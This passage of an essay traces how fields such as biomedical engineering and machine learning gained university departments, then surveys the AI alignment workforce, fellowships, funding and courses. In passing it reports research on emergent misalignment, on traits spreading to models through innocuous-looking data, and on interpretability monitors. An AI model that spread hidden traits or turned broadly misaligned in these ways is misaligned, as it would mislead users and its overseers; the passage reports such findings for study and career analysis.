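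The field then grew slowly. In a foreword to the Biomedical Engineering Society's *Celebrating 35 years of Biomedical Engineering*, Peter Katona counts about 40 American degree programs in 1975 and only about 50 in 1990. Medical companies were not yet looking for biomedical engineers. Research money was also hard to get, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*. NIH regularly turned down proposals with a lot of engineering, which it considered the business of the National Science Foundation, and the foundation thought engineering with a lot of medicine belonged at NIH.

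The Whitaker Foundation set out to change this. It began work in 1976, after the death of Uncas Whitaker, who had made his fortune manufacturing electrical connectors. In 1991, its governing committee decided to spend all the foundation's money on biomedical engineering and close in 2006. Annual spending rose from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million, according to The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*. The foundation awarded $805 million in all, more than $710 million of it for biomedical engineering.

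The foundation's money paid for nearly every stage of an academic career. *BME 2.0* (Miller, Brightman and colleagues, 2023) lists fellowships for 400 graduate students, grants to 1,500 junior professors and 110 awards of $1 million each for hiring faculty. The foundation also paid for courses, company internships and 13 buildings. The research grants helped assistant professors build a record in time for tenure. Peter Ma, who worked on materials for growing cartilage, said he had not been ready to compete for NIH money when he received his grant from the foundation (Bloom, 2005, *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*).

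The foundation also attached conditions to its largest grants, the Leadership Awards. Miller and colleagues report that recipients had to put their new departments in engineering schools and develop a full undergraduate curriculum. Some earlier programs had been divisions of medical schools and had no undergraduates of their own. The curriculum gave each university a reason to keep employing biomedical engineers after the grant ran out, since someone had to teach it.

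Boston University received one of these awards in 2001. The foundation contributed $14 million and the university $18 million, and they had five years to spend it, according to BU Today's *A milestone for biomedical engineering*. The money helped pay for a building, laboratories and 12 new professors, who had their main posts in biomedical engineering and secondary appointments in eight other departments, including physics and pharmacology. A smaller award helped the University of Michigan replace a bioengineering program with a department, according to the university's *$3 million for biomedical engineering department, research center*.

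Undergraduates enrolled quickly. The six-year-old department at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) had 10 full-time professors and more than 270 undergraduates, according to WashU's *Uncas A. Whitaker Hall dedicated* (2002). With more than 27 students per professor, the chair had an easy case to make to the dean.

Estimates of the overall growth vary. The Philanthropy Roundtable counts 22 departments in the early 1990s and 80 afterward. Other estimates put the total near 75 in 2006, almost triple the number ten years earlier, while Bloom reports only a doubling. Sources close to the foundation had an obvious interest in a large number, but Brint and colleagues, who did not, also found rapid growth. In their sample, bioengineering and biotechnology went from 25 places in 1990 to 47 in 2000.

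If the foundation's money produced all of the growth from 22 to 80 departments, each new department cost it about $12 million. This figure is very rough, because much of the money went to individual researchers and existing departments, and universities added a great deal of their own.

Some of the growth would probably have happened without the foundation. Katona, who was its president, mentions advances in biology and growing student interest before Whitaker, and argues that the foundation's money accelerated a process already under way. But he was trying to reassure biomedical engineers that they would be fine without it, so he had a reason to play down its role. The timing suggests its role was large. The number of degree programs rose by about ten in the fifteen years before 1990 and by more than fifty in the thirteen years after, when the foundation was spending most heavily.

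The field also kept its departments after the money stopped. Before it closed, the foundation predicted in slides titled *BME education after Whitaker* that growth would slow and that young professors would miss the research grants most. Congress had already created an NIH institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering at the end of 2000, so researchers had somewhere else to apply. The United States had 118 undergraduate programs in 2018, according to *Regulation and Certification of (Bio)Medical Engineers*.

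According to that article, universities developed biomedical engineering before employers asked for it. Companies and hospitals hadn't asked because they could hire other kinds of engineers for the same work. Jobs in industry came later. Employers competed for computer science students almost from the beginning, so biomedical engineering is better evidence that a funder can deliberately build an academic job market.

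The Ford Foundation's spending on area studies, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s, was probably worth more than Whitaker's $710 million after inflation, but Ford left hiring to the existing departments. Whitaker, by contrast, gave universities money to hire biomedical engineers into departments of biomedical engineering.

### Black studies and women's studies

Black studies is the study of the history, culture and politics of people of African descent, especially in the United States. In November 1968, the Black Student Union and other student groups at San Francisco State College began a strike that lasted almost five months. Their demands included a school of ethnic studies and a Black studies department with its own professors. The college agreed to both. Students at many other universities made similar demands around the same time.

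Student protests led many universities to create Black studies programs within a few years, without waiting for a market in Black studies PhDs. The Ford Foundation gave grants to some of these programs, but students had usually forced the decision to create them. Computers had a similar effect on computer science, as did the Whitaker Foundation's money on biomedical engineering.

Women's studies spread soon afterward. San Diego State College opened one of the first programs in 1970, after a campaign by students, teachers and local women. The Ford Foundation began funding research fellowships on women's role in society in 1972 and later supported research centers on several campuses. But most universities set up women's studies as a program rather than a department, and its teachers kept their posts in departments of English, history or sociology.

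Black studies and women's studies had no PhD programs of their own when they hired their first professors. Temple University started the first PhD program in African American studies in 1988, and Emory University started the first in women's studies in 1990. Until then, for about two decades, everyone who taught these subjects had trained in something else. A historian of slavery could move from a history department to a Black studies department and back, which made joining one less risky. The disadvantage was that historians and literary scholars often had a say in who got tenure, particularly when an appointment was joint with an older department.

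Both fields kept growing after the protests ended. Women's and gender studies grew from 47 places to 170, among the fastest growth in the sample, although many of these places were programs without faculty lines. Brint and colleagues count Black studies under ethnic studies, so their figures don't separate it from fields such as Chicano studies. Donors helped modestly. Gifts of $100,000 to $1 million for the fields Brint and colleagues call "new culture and identity" rose from about $3 million in 1990 to $11 million in 2000. The Whitaker Foundation was then spending about six times as much each year on biomedical engineering alone.

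Relatively few students majored in these subjects. American colleges awarded only 763 bachelor's degrees in women's and gender studies in 2000, about one for every 47 in computer and information science. Many more students took a course or two, sometimes to meet a requirement. These enrollments give a department some of the protection that physics gets from its introductory courses, but less than a large major would. Such departments depend more on the support of administrators, which makes them more vulnerable when politicians or donors turn against them.

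These cases fit Abbott's account better than they first seem to. A new field can get departments before it has a job market, but those departments have to hire from the disciplines for a long time.

### Machine learning and AI

Machine learning is the part of AI concerned with systems that improve by learning from data. In 1997, Tom Mitchell co-founded a center for it at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for Automated Learning and Discovery (Spice, 2018, *Mitchell Named CMU's Interim Dean of School of Computer Science*). In 2006, the university turned the center into a Machine Learning Department, which it describes as the world's first academic department of its kind.

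A blog post from the time, *The Machine Learning Department*, gives a practical reason for the change of name. Hardly anyone thought of themselves as an "Automated Learner and Discoverer", but plenty of people thought of themselves as machine learners. The post also discusses whether machine learning should have a department at all. Mitchell had argued in a paper that it should, because the field studies how to build systems that improve with experience and what laws govern all learning, which computer science and statistics do not.

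Few good questions lead to a department, however, and it probably mattered more that Carnegie Mellon already had an entire school of computer science. The new department was one of six in that school, according to KDnuggets' *Carnegie Mellon Establishes Nation's First Machine Learning Department* (2006). A university with a single computer science department would have had to split that department to create a new one.

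Being in that school also protected the department's students. Their degree has an unusual name, but computer science departments and companies know what it means and hire people who have it. The department also hires people trained in computer science, such as Zico Kolter, who has a PhD in the field from Stanford and later became the department's head.

Twenty years on, most American universities have not followed Carnegie Mellon in creating a machine learning department, even though the subject became one of the most sought-after in the world. They still teach it through computer science, statistics and engineering departments, and computer science departments could hire more machine learning researchers without creating a new department. This is close to reabsorption, but the field has done well, since machine learning now makes up a large part of computer science.

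Universities have been quicker to create AI degrees. Carnegie Mellon began offering a bachelor's degree in AI in 2018, and many others have followed. City St George's, University of London, started three- and four-year undergraduate AI degrees in September 2026. Students begin with mathematics, statistics and programming, move on to machine learning and computer vision, and complete a 450-hour individual project. A computer science department could teach most of this with its existing staff, so a new AI degree need not lead to an AI department, just as most biochemistry degrees did not lead to biochemistry departments.

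Some universities have gone further and changed their structure. The University of South Florida opened a college of AI, cybersecurity and computing in 2025, helped by a $40 million gift. A college has its own dean and budget, which gives it more control over hiring than a center has. But this one combines AI with older computing subjects, and many of its professors came from the university's computer science department.

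WashU is spreading its new AI hires across six schools instead of grouping them together. Its *AI Faculty Cluster Hire* describes a plan to recruit more than 30 professors over three years under four themes, which range from the governance of AI to its use in medical imaging and the arts. In Arts and Sciences, any department could propose a search by October 15, 2026. An advisory council to the dean reviews the proposals and sends the ones it supports to the provost.

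A philosophy department that wins one of these posts will presumably look for a philosopher who works on AI, and its members will later vote on whether that person gets tenure. The provost can choose the topic, but the department decides what counts as good work on it. If interest in AI and philosophy fades, the department will still have a philosopher. For biomedical engineering, by contrast, WashU founded a department in the 1990s and gave it ten professors in six years. The new AI posts would be enough for three departments of that size, but in Arts and Sciences they will go to fields that already have departments.

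### What the successful fields had in common

In the fields that won departments, many universities acted within a few years of each other, and each time something outside the universities led them to act together. Computers arrived on every large campus in the same decade, the Whitaker Foundation paid dozens of universities to make similar changes, and student protests spread from campus to campus. When Carnegie Mellon created its machine learning department, few other universities did the same, and the department remains unusual.

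All of these fields also hired their first professors from older disciplines. They had to, because a field can't have PhDs before it has PhD programs, but it worked only because people in the older disciplines were willing and able to move. Fields without departments also recruit from other disciplines, but the successful fields had posts of their own for these recruits and eventually trained the next generation of professors themselves.

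Graduates could find jobs even when the new field had few departments. Computer scientists went to companies, the early Black studies professors could return to history or English, and machine learning PhDs could join computer science departments. These alternatives made it reasonable to study a field before anyone knew whether it would last. They can also leave a field short of people, as happened in computer science when companies hired professors faster than universities could replace them.

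Student numbers mattered more for keeping departments than for starting them. Purdue's computer science department ran for five years without offering a bachelor's degree, and San Francisco State promised a Black studies department before students could major in the subject. Later, enrollments gave computer science and biomedical engineering a claim to new faculty posts that women's studies has rarely had. This may be one reason women's studies remains a program rather than a department on so many campuses.

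A list of successes can make these conditions look more reliable than they are, because other fields may have met all of them and failed. Area studies and Harvard's Department of Social Relations suggest that a field struggles without its own professorships at many universities. Area studies had money, students and centers on many campuses but few professorships of its own, while Social Relations had professorships almost only at Harvard.

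Outside money seems to have worked best when it created commitments that a university could not easily drop. When Whitaker's grant to Boston University ended in 2006, the university still had 12 more professors, a new building and an undergraduate program that needed both.

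## Who trains, pays and employs alignment researchers?

About 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, according to the most detailed count by organization. Fewer than a quarter of them were at universities, and the rest worked for nonprofits, companies and government institutes. Many newcomers reach these jobs through fellowship programs, where they train for weeks or months by doing research under a mentor but don't earn a degree. Counts of this workforce usually cover AI safety as a whole, so it is unclear how many of the 600 would call themselves alignment researchers.

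### How many people work in the field

The count comes from a blog post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists 67 active organizations and research groups and estimates the full-time staff of each. The table sorts these organizations and groups by type of employer. Its totals are approximate because a few small groups are hard to classify.

| Employer | Full-time staff | Share | Largest entries |
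|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 254 | 42% | METR (31), Apart Research (30) |
| Universities | 136 | 23% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), David Krueger's group (15) |
| Large AI companies | 90 | 15% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) |
| Smaller companies | 73 | 12% | Goodfire (29), Conjecture (10) |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute (50) |

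The post counts another 500 people in non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. In 2022, its author counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

For each organization, the author looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent research, then made "an intuitive guess". This works tolerably for a nonprofit that lists its ten employees on its website, but much less well for OpenAI, which has thousands of employees and appears in the count with 15.

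Other estimates for the large companies are far higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough count for Bloomberg in March and found about 373 safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4 percent of their employees. About 200 were at OpenAI. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, estimated in 2025 that more than 500 people worked on alignment "in some sense" in companies' post-training teams. These teams adjust a model after its main training so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers.

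These figures differ mainly because they cover different jobs. The 90 people in the table work on dedicated safety or interpretability teams, while Olson counted safety-oriented roles more generally. Much of what post-training teams do would be necessary to sell a chatbot even if nobody worried about alignment. Companies employ far more safety staff than nonprofits or universities by Olson's figure, but nonprofits employ the most by the narrower count.

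The total for the whole field may also be too low. One reader noticed that the 2025 post had raised its author's earlier estimates for past years, as if the earlier counts had missed people, and suggested that the true number could be 50 to 100 percent higher. The author attributed part of the change to a simpler method, which assumes that every organization has always had its current number of staff. That assumption inflates the estimates for early years, so the post's growth rate of 21 percent a year for technical staff is probably too low.

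A reliable count of alignment researchers for 2026 does not seem to exist. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the job market compiled in late April 2026, lists one among the information that somebody should publish.

### From a first course to a job

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from 2026, sets out the usual route into alignment for someone with no research experience, such as a software engineer. It starts with two short courses from BlueDot, a training organization, which take five and six days. Students can also join a campus group. ERA's *Our Fellows*, a list of participants in one fellowship program, includes a student who co-leads the alignment group at MIT and another who leads policy research for the one at Harvard.

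She would then take ARENA, a month of programming exercises on how language models work, either in person or by herself with the online materials. After that she could apply to SPAR, a part-time, unpaid online fellowship she could do while keeping her job. About 20 percent of people who apply to several SPAR projects get a place. She would aim to produce a publishable result there, which might take several such fellowships.

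With a good paper, she could apply for a full-time fellowship. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs the best known one. It offered its autumn 2026 fellows ten weeks of research with $5,000 a month as a stipend, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Their mentors came from organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. If our engineer did well, she would be ready to apply for research jobs. By the guide's estimate, the whole career change takes the median person a year or more, which is still much less time than a PhD.

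Most of these programs do not require a PhD or earlier publications, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). But the roadmap estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median person who gets into a full-time fellowship has already been first author of a paper at a leading machine learning conference, or done something comparable. That is a respectable achievement for a PhD student. Many fellows therefore probably learned much of what they know about doing research at a university, even if the fellowship introduced them to alignment.

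Applying also takes time. MATS says an application takes one or two hours, but *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes one that took 22. The general form took four hours and the applications to individual mentors took 13, followed by a two-hour coding test and a three-hour work test. MATS also asked for two references, and it didn't make the applicant an offer.

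AI companies run fellowships too. Anthropic accepted 32 of more than 2,000 applicants to its program in the fall of 2025. In one project Anthropic describes, fellows used a model that "loved" owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. This matters for alignment because a bad trait could spread the same way through data that looks harmless. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship scheduled for September 2026 to February 2027.

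*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, using data not yet published at the time, that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The rate for MATS's summer 2026 program is about 5 percent. These rates make entering the field look harder than it is, because the same people apply to many programs. If 1,000 people each apply to ten programs with 30 places each, every program accepts 3 percent of its applicants, but up to 300 of the 1,000 get a place. Low rates also don't prove a shortage of places, since many programs leave places unfilled because their organizers think too few applicants are good enough.

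### What happens to fellows afterward

The same review projected that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 1,100 people in the 2025 count of the entire field, technical and non-technical.

MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have co-founded organizations in the field. More than 200 alumni work at places such as Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR. If 80 percent of the 2026 fellows found such work, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year and more than double in size. That seems unlikely, even if the 2025 count missed many people.

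Part of the explanation is that the total counts some people more than once. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that 21.5 percent had done at least one other fellowship. Some of the 2026 fellows may also be part-time participants who never planned to leave their jobs. MATS is prestigious, so its alumni probably have better prospects than most.

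Clay also estimated that about 80 percent of fellows across the nine programs stayed in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. But he could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field after a few months have less reason to do so. He produced the estimate quickly, partly with AI tools and without a fixed definition of working in AI safety, and describes it as a rough indication. He estimated separately that about 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

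MATS's own survey data have a similar weakness. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025, warns that its 123 respondents chose to take part and were disproportionately successful.

Results from soon after a program look less impressive. MATS followed 36 people who stayed for an extension after its early 2024 program. Within five months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety and 17 percent had not found a job. Only 6 percent were at technical safety organizations, while 33 percent were doing independent research and 22 percent were pursuing a PhD. Independent researchers usually live on grants, so people counted as working in AI safety can include those whose money runs out in six months as well as permanent employees at Anthropic.

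None of these figures measure how much the fellowships accomplish. A program that accepts one applicant in twenty and selects for serious interest in alignment will have alumni who work on alignment even if it teaches them nothing. Measuring its effect would require comparing fellows with similar applicants who narrowly missed admission.

### Why senior researchers are scarce

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that many organizations couldn't take on more junior researchers because they had too few senior ones to supervise them. A ten-week fellowship can produce a promising newcomer, but learning to choose good problems and guide other people's work takes years.

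Organizations therefore look for people who need little supervision, which makes it harder for others to get the experience they need to become senior researchers. Some larger employers had enough people to supervise more staff, but internal hiring limits kept them from hiring as many as they could supervise.

AI may be making the shortage worse. The managers told MATS that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it. The managers expected to need fewer people for routine technical work within two to five years. The skills they expected to need more, such as judging which research is worth doing, are the slowest to teach. These forecasts come from a few managers, and MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions.

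Fellowships are also poor preparation for some company jobs. According to the interviews, leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of building safety measures into products. They mostly fill the product safety jobs with their existing engineers, because fellows can't practice on a company's private code.

### Who decides that someone is competent

At MATS, people apply to particular mentors. Pivotal Research, which runs another fellowship, tells applicants that a strong match with a specific mentor can often matter more than their overall background. One researcher's opinion can therefore be enough to bring someone into the field.

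That opinion often matters again when the fellow looks for a job. The managers MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a researcher they knew and trusted, more than on credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave ordinary academic references little weight, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

This resembles academic hiring, where departments also trust some supervisors more than others. An alignment researcher's praise persuades METR for much the same reason that a well-known historian's praise persuades a history department. But the historian's student also has a PhD, which means that several professors have read her dissertation and agreed that it meets the discipline's standard. She keeps the degree even if she falls out with her supervisor, whereas a fellow who falls out with a mentor may have little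 to show except a paper.

Some of the managers wanted mentors to fill out a standard evaluation of qualities such as independence and research judgment, which would give fellows something closer to a credential. They also found that three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision. A PhD provides several more years of evidence.

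Tenure differs even more from anything in alignment. A tenure review can be unfair, but it draws on years of work and many people's opinions, and the job that follows is hard to lose. At a company or nonprofit, a manager can decide within a few weeks that a researcher is excellent, and another can reverse that decision the following year.

Under the quicker system, a talented programmer doesn't need to spend six years on a PhD before anyone takes her seriously, and someone who has watched her work for three months may know more about her ability than a committee that has read her résumé. But people who don't know the right researchers are easy to miss. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that programs lose many promising candidates for fairly random reasons, since reviewers with thousands of applications can spend only a short time on each.

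Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that academic authority rests on shared practices, including peer review and professional autonomy, that give people reasons to trust research beyond their trust in the individuals who produced it. Alignment researchers have borrowed peer review from computer science. They submit papers to the same conferences as other machine learning researchers, and a conference paper helps them get fellowships and jobs. Professional autonomy is harder to borrow because it depends on the employer.

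### Philanthropic funding

People who want to do independent research or start an organization need to persuade a grantmaker to fund them. According to a grantmaker cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, only 30 to 60 grantmakers in the world work on AI safety, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The review's author thinks well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from one organization, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It pays for research and for much of the route into the field. It offers grants to people who want to change careers and helps fund MATS, alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. It does not support whole categories of projects, so people with those projects have to seek money from much smaller funders.

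Experienced researchers rarely become grantmakers. One grantmaker told the review's author that the loss from moving a senior person out of research can outweigh the gain, so foundations often hire someone young who shares their goals and give them time to learn. Another grantmaker joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school. In academic peer review, by contrast, established researchers usually judge grant applications in their own subject, though inexperienced grantmakers can still make good decisions.

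Grantmakers also have more proposals than they can properly consider. Money alone won't fix this, because someone has to decide which projects deserve it, and foundations can hire and train only so many people at a time. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. The review predicted that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring much more money into AI safety than the field was ready to manage. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its shareholders can now sell stock and donate the proceeds.

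### Companies' influence on research

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety papers from five AI companies with those from six American universities. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to help identify the 1,178 that were about safety or reliability. Of these, 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

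The companies' papers were cited far more often. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received many more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, the companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22, with credit for joint papers divided.

Citations are a crude measure because researchers will cite the paper describing a company's widely used model whether or not the research is especially good. The study also leaves out nonprofits such as METR and every university except the six, so it cannot measure the companies' share of all safety research. It does show that people in the field give a lot of attention to what a few companies publish.

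Strauss and colleagues worry that companies neglect problems that arise once people are using their systems, such as persuasion, misinformation or mistakes in medical and financial settings. Only 4 percent of corporate papers dealt with these problems, while corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They argue that companies have little incentive to investigate harms from their own products. But the share was only 6 percent among university papers, even though universities don't sell these products. Access to data probably explains some of this, since the companies hold the records of how people use their models and outsiders can rarely see them.

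In China, most safety research groups are at universities rather than companies, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why the field does so little research on human participants. Several interviewees distrusted research from companies. A policy manager at a nonprofit said companies had business reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and thought it problematic that people assumed the companies' scientists must know best. Another interviewee saw the opposite prejudice among people in AI safety, who doubted that much good research comes from traditional academia.

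University researchers described pressure from their own supervisors. One PhD student's adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and build more capable AI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while making the work look like an ordinary AI PhD. Other researchers had mentors or institutions that discouraged or undervalued studies of people. One researcher had to abandon a study because it would have cost $300,000, while another said a computational paper cost less than $1,000.

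About 71 percent of the survey's respondents worked in academia, and the interviews attracted people who already cared about research on human participants. The survey and interviews are therefore better evidence of how academics see companies than of what happens inside them. Still, they are a reminder that not everyone at a university can choose their research topic. Tenured professors usually can, but a PhD student may have no more choice than a company employee.

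### When an employer changes direction

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team had long hoped to identify every part of a neural network and explain what it does. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would turn to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

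Lindsey gave scientific and practical reasons. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had been hard to reach, but the team was making good progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic was already using such tools to build monitors for its working systems, though the team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main defense.

A university research group could have made the same choice from the same evidence, but a tenured professor who still believed in a complete explanation could keep working on it as long as she could find money and students. An Anthropic researcher who disagreed would have to persuade the company or leave and lose access to its private models. Other groups can continue the older program. The 2025 count includes several that specialize in interpretability, such as the company Goodfire and the university group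 led by David Bau. But Anthropic had the largest safety staff of any company on that list, so its choices affect what newcomers learn and which skills will get them hired.

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals. Leike, however, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

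A former researcher interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left by that August. OpenAI kept working on alignment. Arb Research found several safety teams there in 2025, including one called Alignment, but no named successor to Superalignment. In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded a small group, Mission Alignment, and called this a routine reorganization. Despite its name, that group mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public.

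OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he can rarely tell researchers what to do, because "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". This is probably partly true, since good AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find other jobs. But the Superalignment team needed large amounts of computing power, and the company decided how much the team got.

Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 and continued much the same research. Competition between companies can protect a line of work much as a national job market protects a historian who is unhappy with a job in Iowa, at least for researchers whom another company wants to hire. Some people leave the companies altogether. Axios (2026) reported in February that several AI researchers were resigning or speaking publicly about the dangers of their companies' technology, including one who was leaving Anthropic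 partly to write poetry.

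## How far has alignment entered university teaching and faculty hiring?

Several universities now teach AI safety for credit, and some professors who work on alignment have tenure. But no American university seems to offer a major or a PhD in alignment, and the professors hold their posts in computer science, statistics, mathematics and other established disciplines. Most of the courses and degrees use the broader name "AI safety", and some cover much more alignment than others. The field also has a journal and an association, both very new.

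### From reading groups to courses for credit

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs an eight-week reading group for newcomers. According to MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), participants meet weekly in small sections to discuss topics such as badly specified rewards, deceptive models and interpretability, and have no work to do between meetings. A busy physics student can easily join, but an employer or admissions committee can learn very little about her from her attendance.

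Boaz Barak, a computer science professor, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in the fall of 2025 with four teaching assistants, one of whom described it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. The course attracted 274 expressions of interest. Applicants had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. About 70 students enrolled, roughly half of them experienced undergraduates and the rest graduate students. For the midterm, they recreated one of five published papers with a small change of their own. Their final project was a research paper and a poster.

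The assistant doubted that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates alone, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades. The course also took a lot of staff time. Both would be problems for a major built from courses like this one, since a major has to work for students who are only moderately interested.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, replied that the foundation would like more universities to offer the course and might help with administrative costs. Such help would be a cheap way to spread the course, but it would not add any professors. The Whitaker Foundation, by contrast, paid universities to hire biomedical engineers.

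*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) looks at courses at Stanford, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, among others. These typically teach how AI models work, then how they fail, then how to test for failures. Berkeley's course falls between a reading group and an ordinary course, because students teach it to other students for credit. A commenter on *Call for suggestions*, an online post about planning the Harvard course, mentions a similar course at the University of Toronto.

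Tan and colleagues also taught a seven-week course at a Japanese university in 2024. Its 35 students worked in groups to identify a risk, plan a test for it and propose a remedy. They did no programming. Their final presentation and report counted for half the grade. Tan and colleagues found that most existing courses on AI and society at Japanese universities emphasized ethics and general AI literacy over technical safety.

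In France, a nonprofit called the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) teaches accredited courses at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris and in a master's program in mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. CeSIA says about 100 students a year at the two schools use its textbook. This arrangement makes it easy for a university to add or drop the subject, because it doesn't have to hire a professor.

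Some alignment courses are too short to fit into a degree in the usual way. Oxford held a five-day course in October 2025, with guest lecturers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere (Barez 2025, *AI Safety and Alignment*).

There doesn't seem to be a published count of universities that teach AI safety or alignment for credit. The examples here come from nine institutions, excluding Oxford's short course. The true number is certainly higher, because Tan and colleagues chose their courses as illustrations and didn't try to find every course. Even fifty would be few compared with the hundreds of colleges that teach introductory sociology.

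### Majors, minors and master's degrees

For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026), Muzny, Ithier and colleagues searched the websites of computing departments at 569 American institutions, which together produce 86 percent of the country's computer science graduates. They found 73 majors and 89 minors in AI as of April 2026. They sorted the courses these programs require into types such as machine learning, robotics, and responsible or ethical AI, but had no separate type for safety or alignment. More than a third of the 66 majors they could analyze required a course on AI ethics. Such a course might cover alignment for several weeks or not at all.

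A search of computing departments would miss a program in a philosophy department. The University at Albany launched a minor in the ethics and philosophy of AI in January 2026 (Bump (2026)). The University of Maryland has announced a major on AI's effects on people, with courses in philosophy, ethics and public policy (Maryland Today (2026)). Students in these programs may well discuss whether AI systems pursue the right goals, but they are less likely to learn how to train a model to pursue those goals or how to detect when a model is pursuing the wrong ones.

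Computer scientists have not treated alignment as something every undergraduate in their field should know. The 2023 curriculum guidelines from the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, divide AI into twelve topics. Muzny and colleagues' list of these topics includes search, planning, computer vision, and applications and societal impact, but not safety or alignment. The guidelines recommend spending only 12 of the degree's 270 core teaching hours on AI, which leaves little time for a new topic.

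If alignment gets a place in undergraduate degrees, it may well be as a concentration, a set of related courses within an existing major. Muzny and colleagues found more concentrations in AI than majors or minors. They suggest this is because a department can create a concentration within a degree it already has, while a new degree can take one or two years to be approved. A concentration in alignment would appear on students' transcripts, but the computer science department would still decide which courses to offer and who taught them.

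The University of Florida says it is developing the first interdisciplinary master's program in AI safety. The two-year degree would consist of three-course certificates in the ethics of technology, technical safety and governance, followed by a project with a company. About three of the courses would be close to alignment research, which is useful preparation for overseeing a company's use of AI but not much for a research career.

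A program based in Valencia, Spain, teaches AI evaluation, which means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave. In 2026 it planned a pilot for 40 people, with several months of online teaching and a week in person in May. Participants could earn 15 European credits, equal to a quarter of a year's full-time study. The organizers want to turn the pilot into a master's degree, which they see as a first step toward making AI evaluation and safety an academic discipline.

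They argue that academic credentials could help decision-makers judge whose advice to rely on. This is reasonable in a field where so much depends on a mentor's endorsement. But a diploma is a useful signal only once employers know what its holders can do, and they will need to see several years of graduates to learn that. A university can also run a master's program without creating a department.

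Universities are creating degrees in AI governance through existing departments. Oxford's politics department and law faculty will jointly run a master's in law, governance and AI from 2027–28 (University of Oxford, *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc*). Imperial College London's business school and computing department plan a master's in AI, economics and policy for September 2027 (Lee and Singleton, *Imperial launches UK's first master's degree*).

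### Doctoral students and their supervisors

Someone who wants a PhD on alignment usually applies to a computer science department and looks for a sympathetic supervisor there. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours lists 58 people at 36 institutions in its *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*. Berkeley has the most, with five, and Oxford has four, but 24 of the institutions have only one.

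A doctoral program needs more than one professor. A student needs advanced courses, several people to examine her dissertation, and ideally someone else to work with if she falls out with her supervisor. At most of these universities, an alignment student would have to rely on people who work on other subjects for all of this. If the one alignment researcher left, the university might have nobody else to supervise her.

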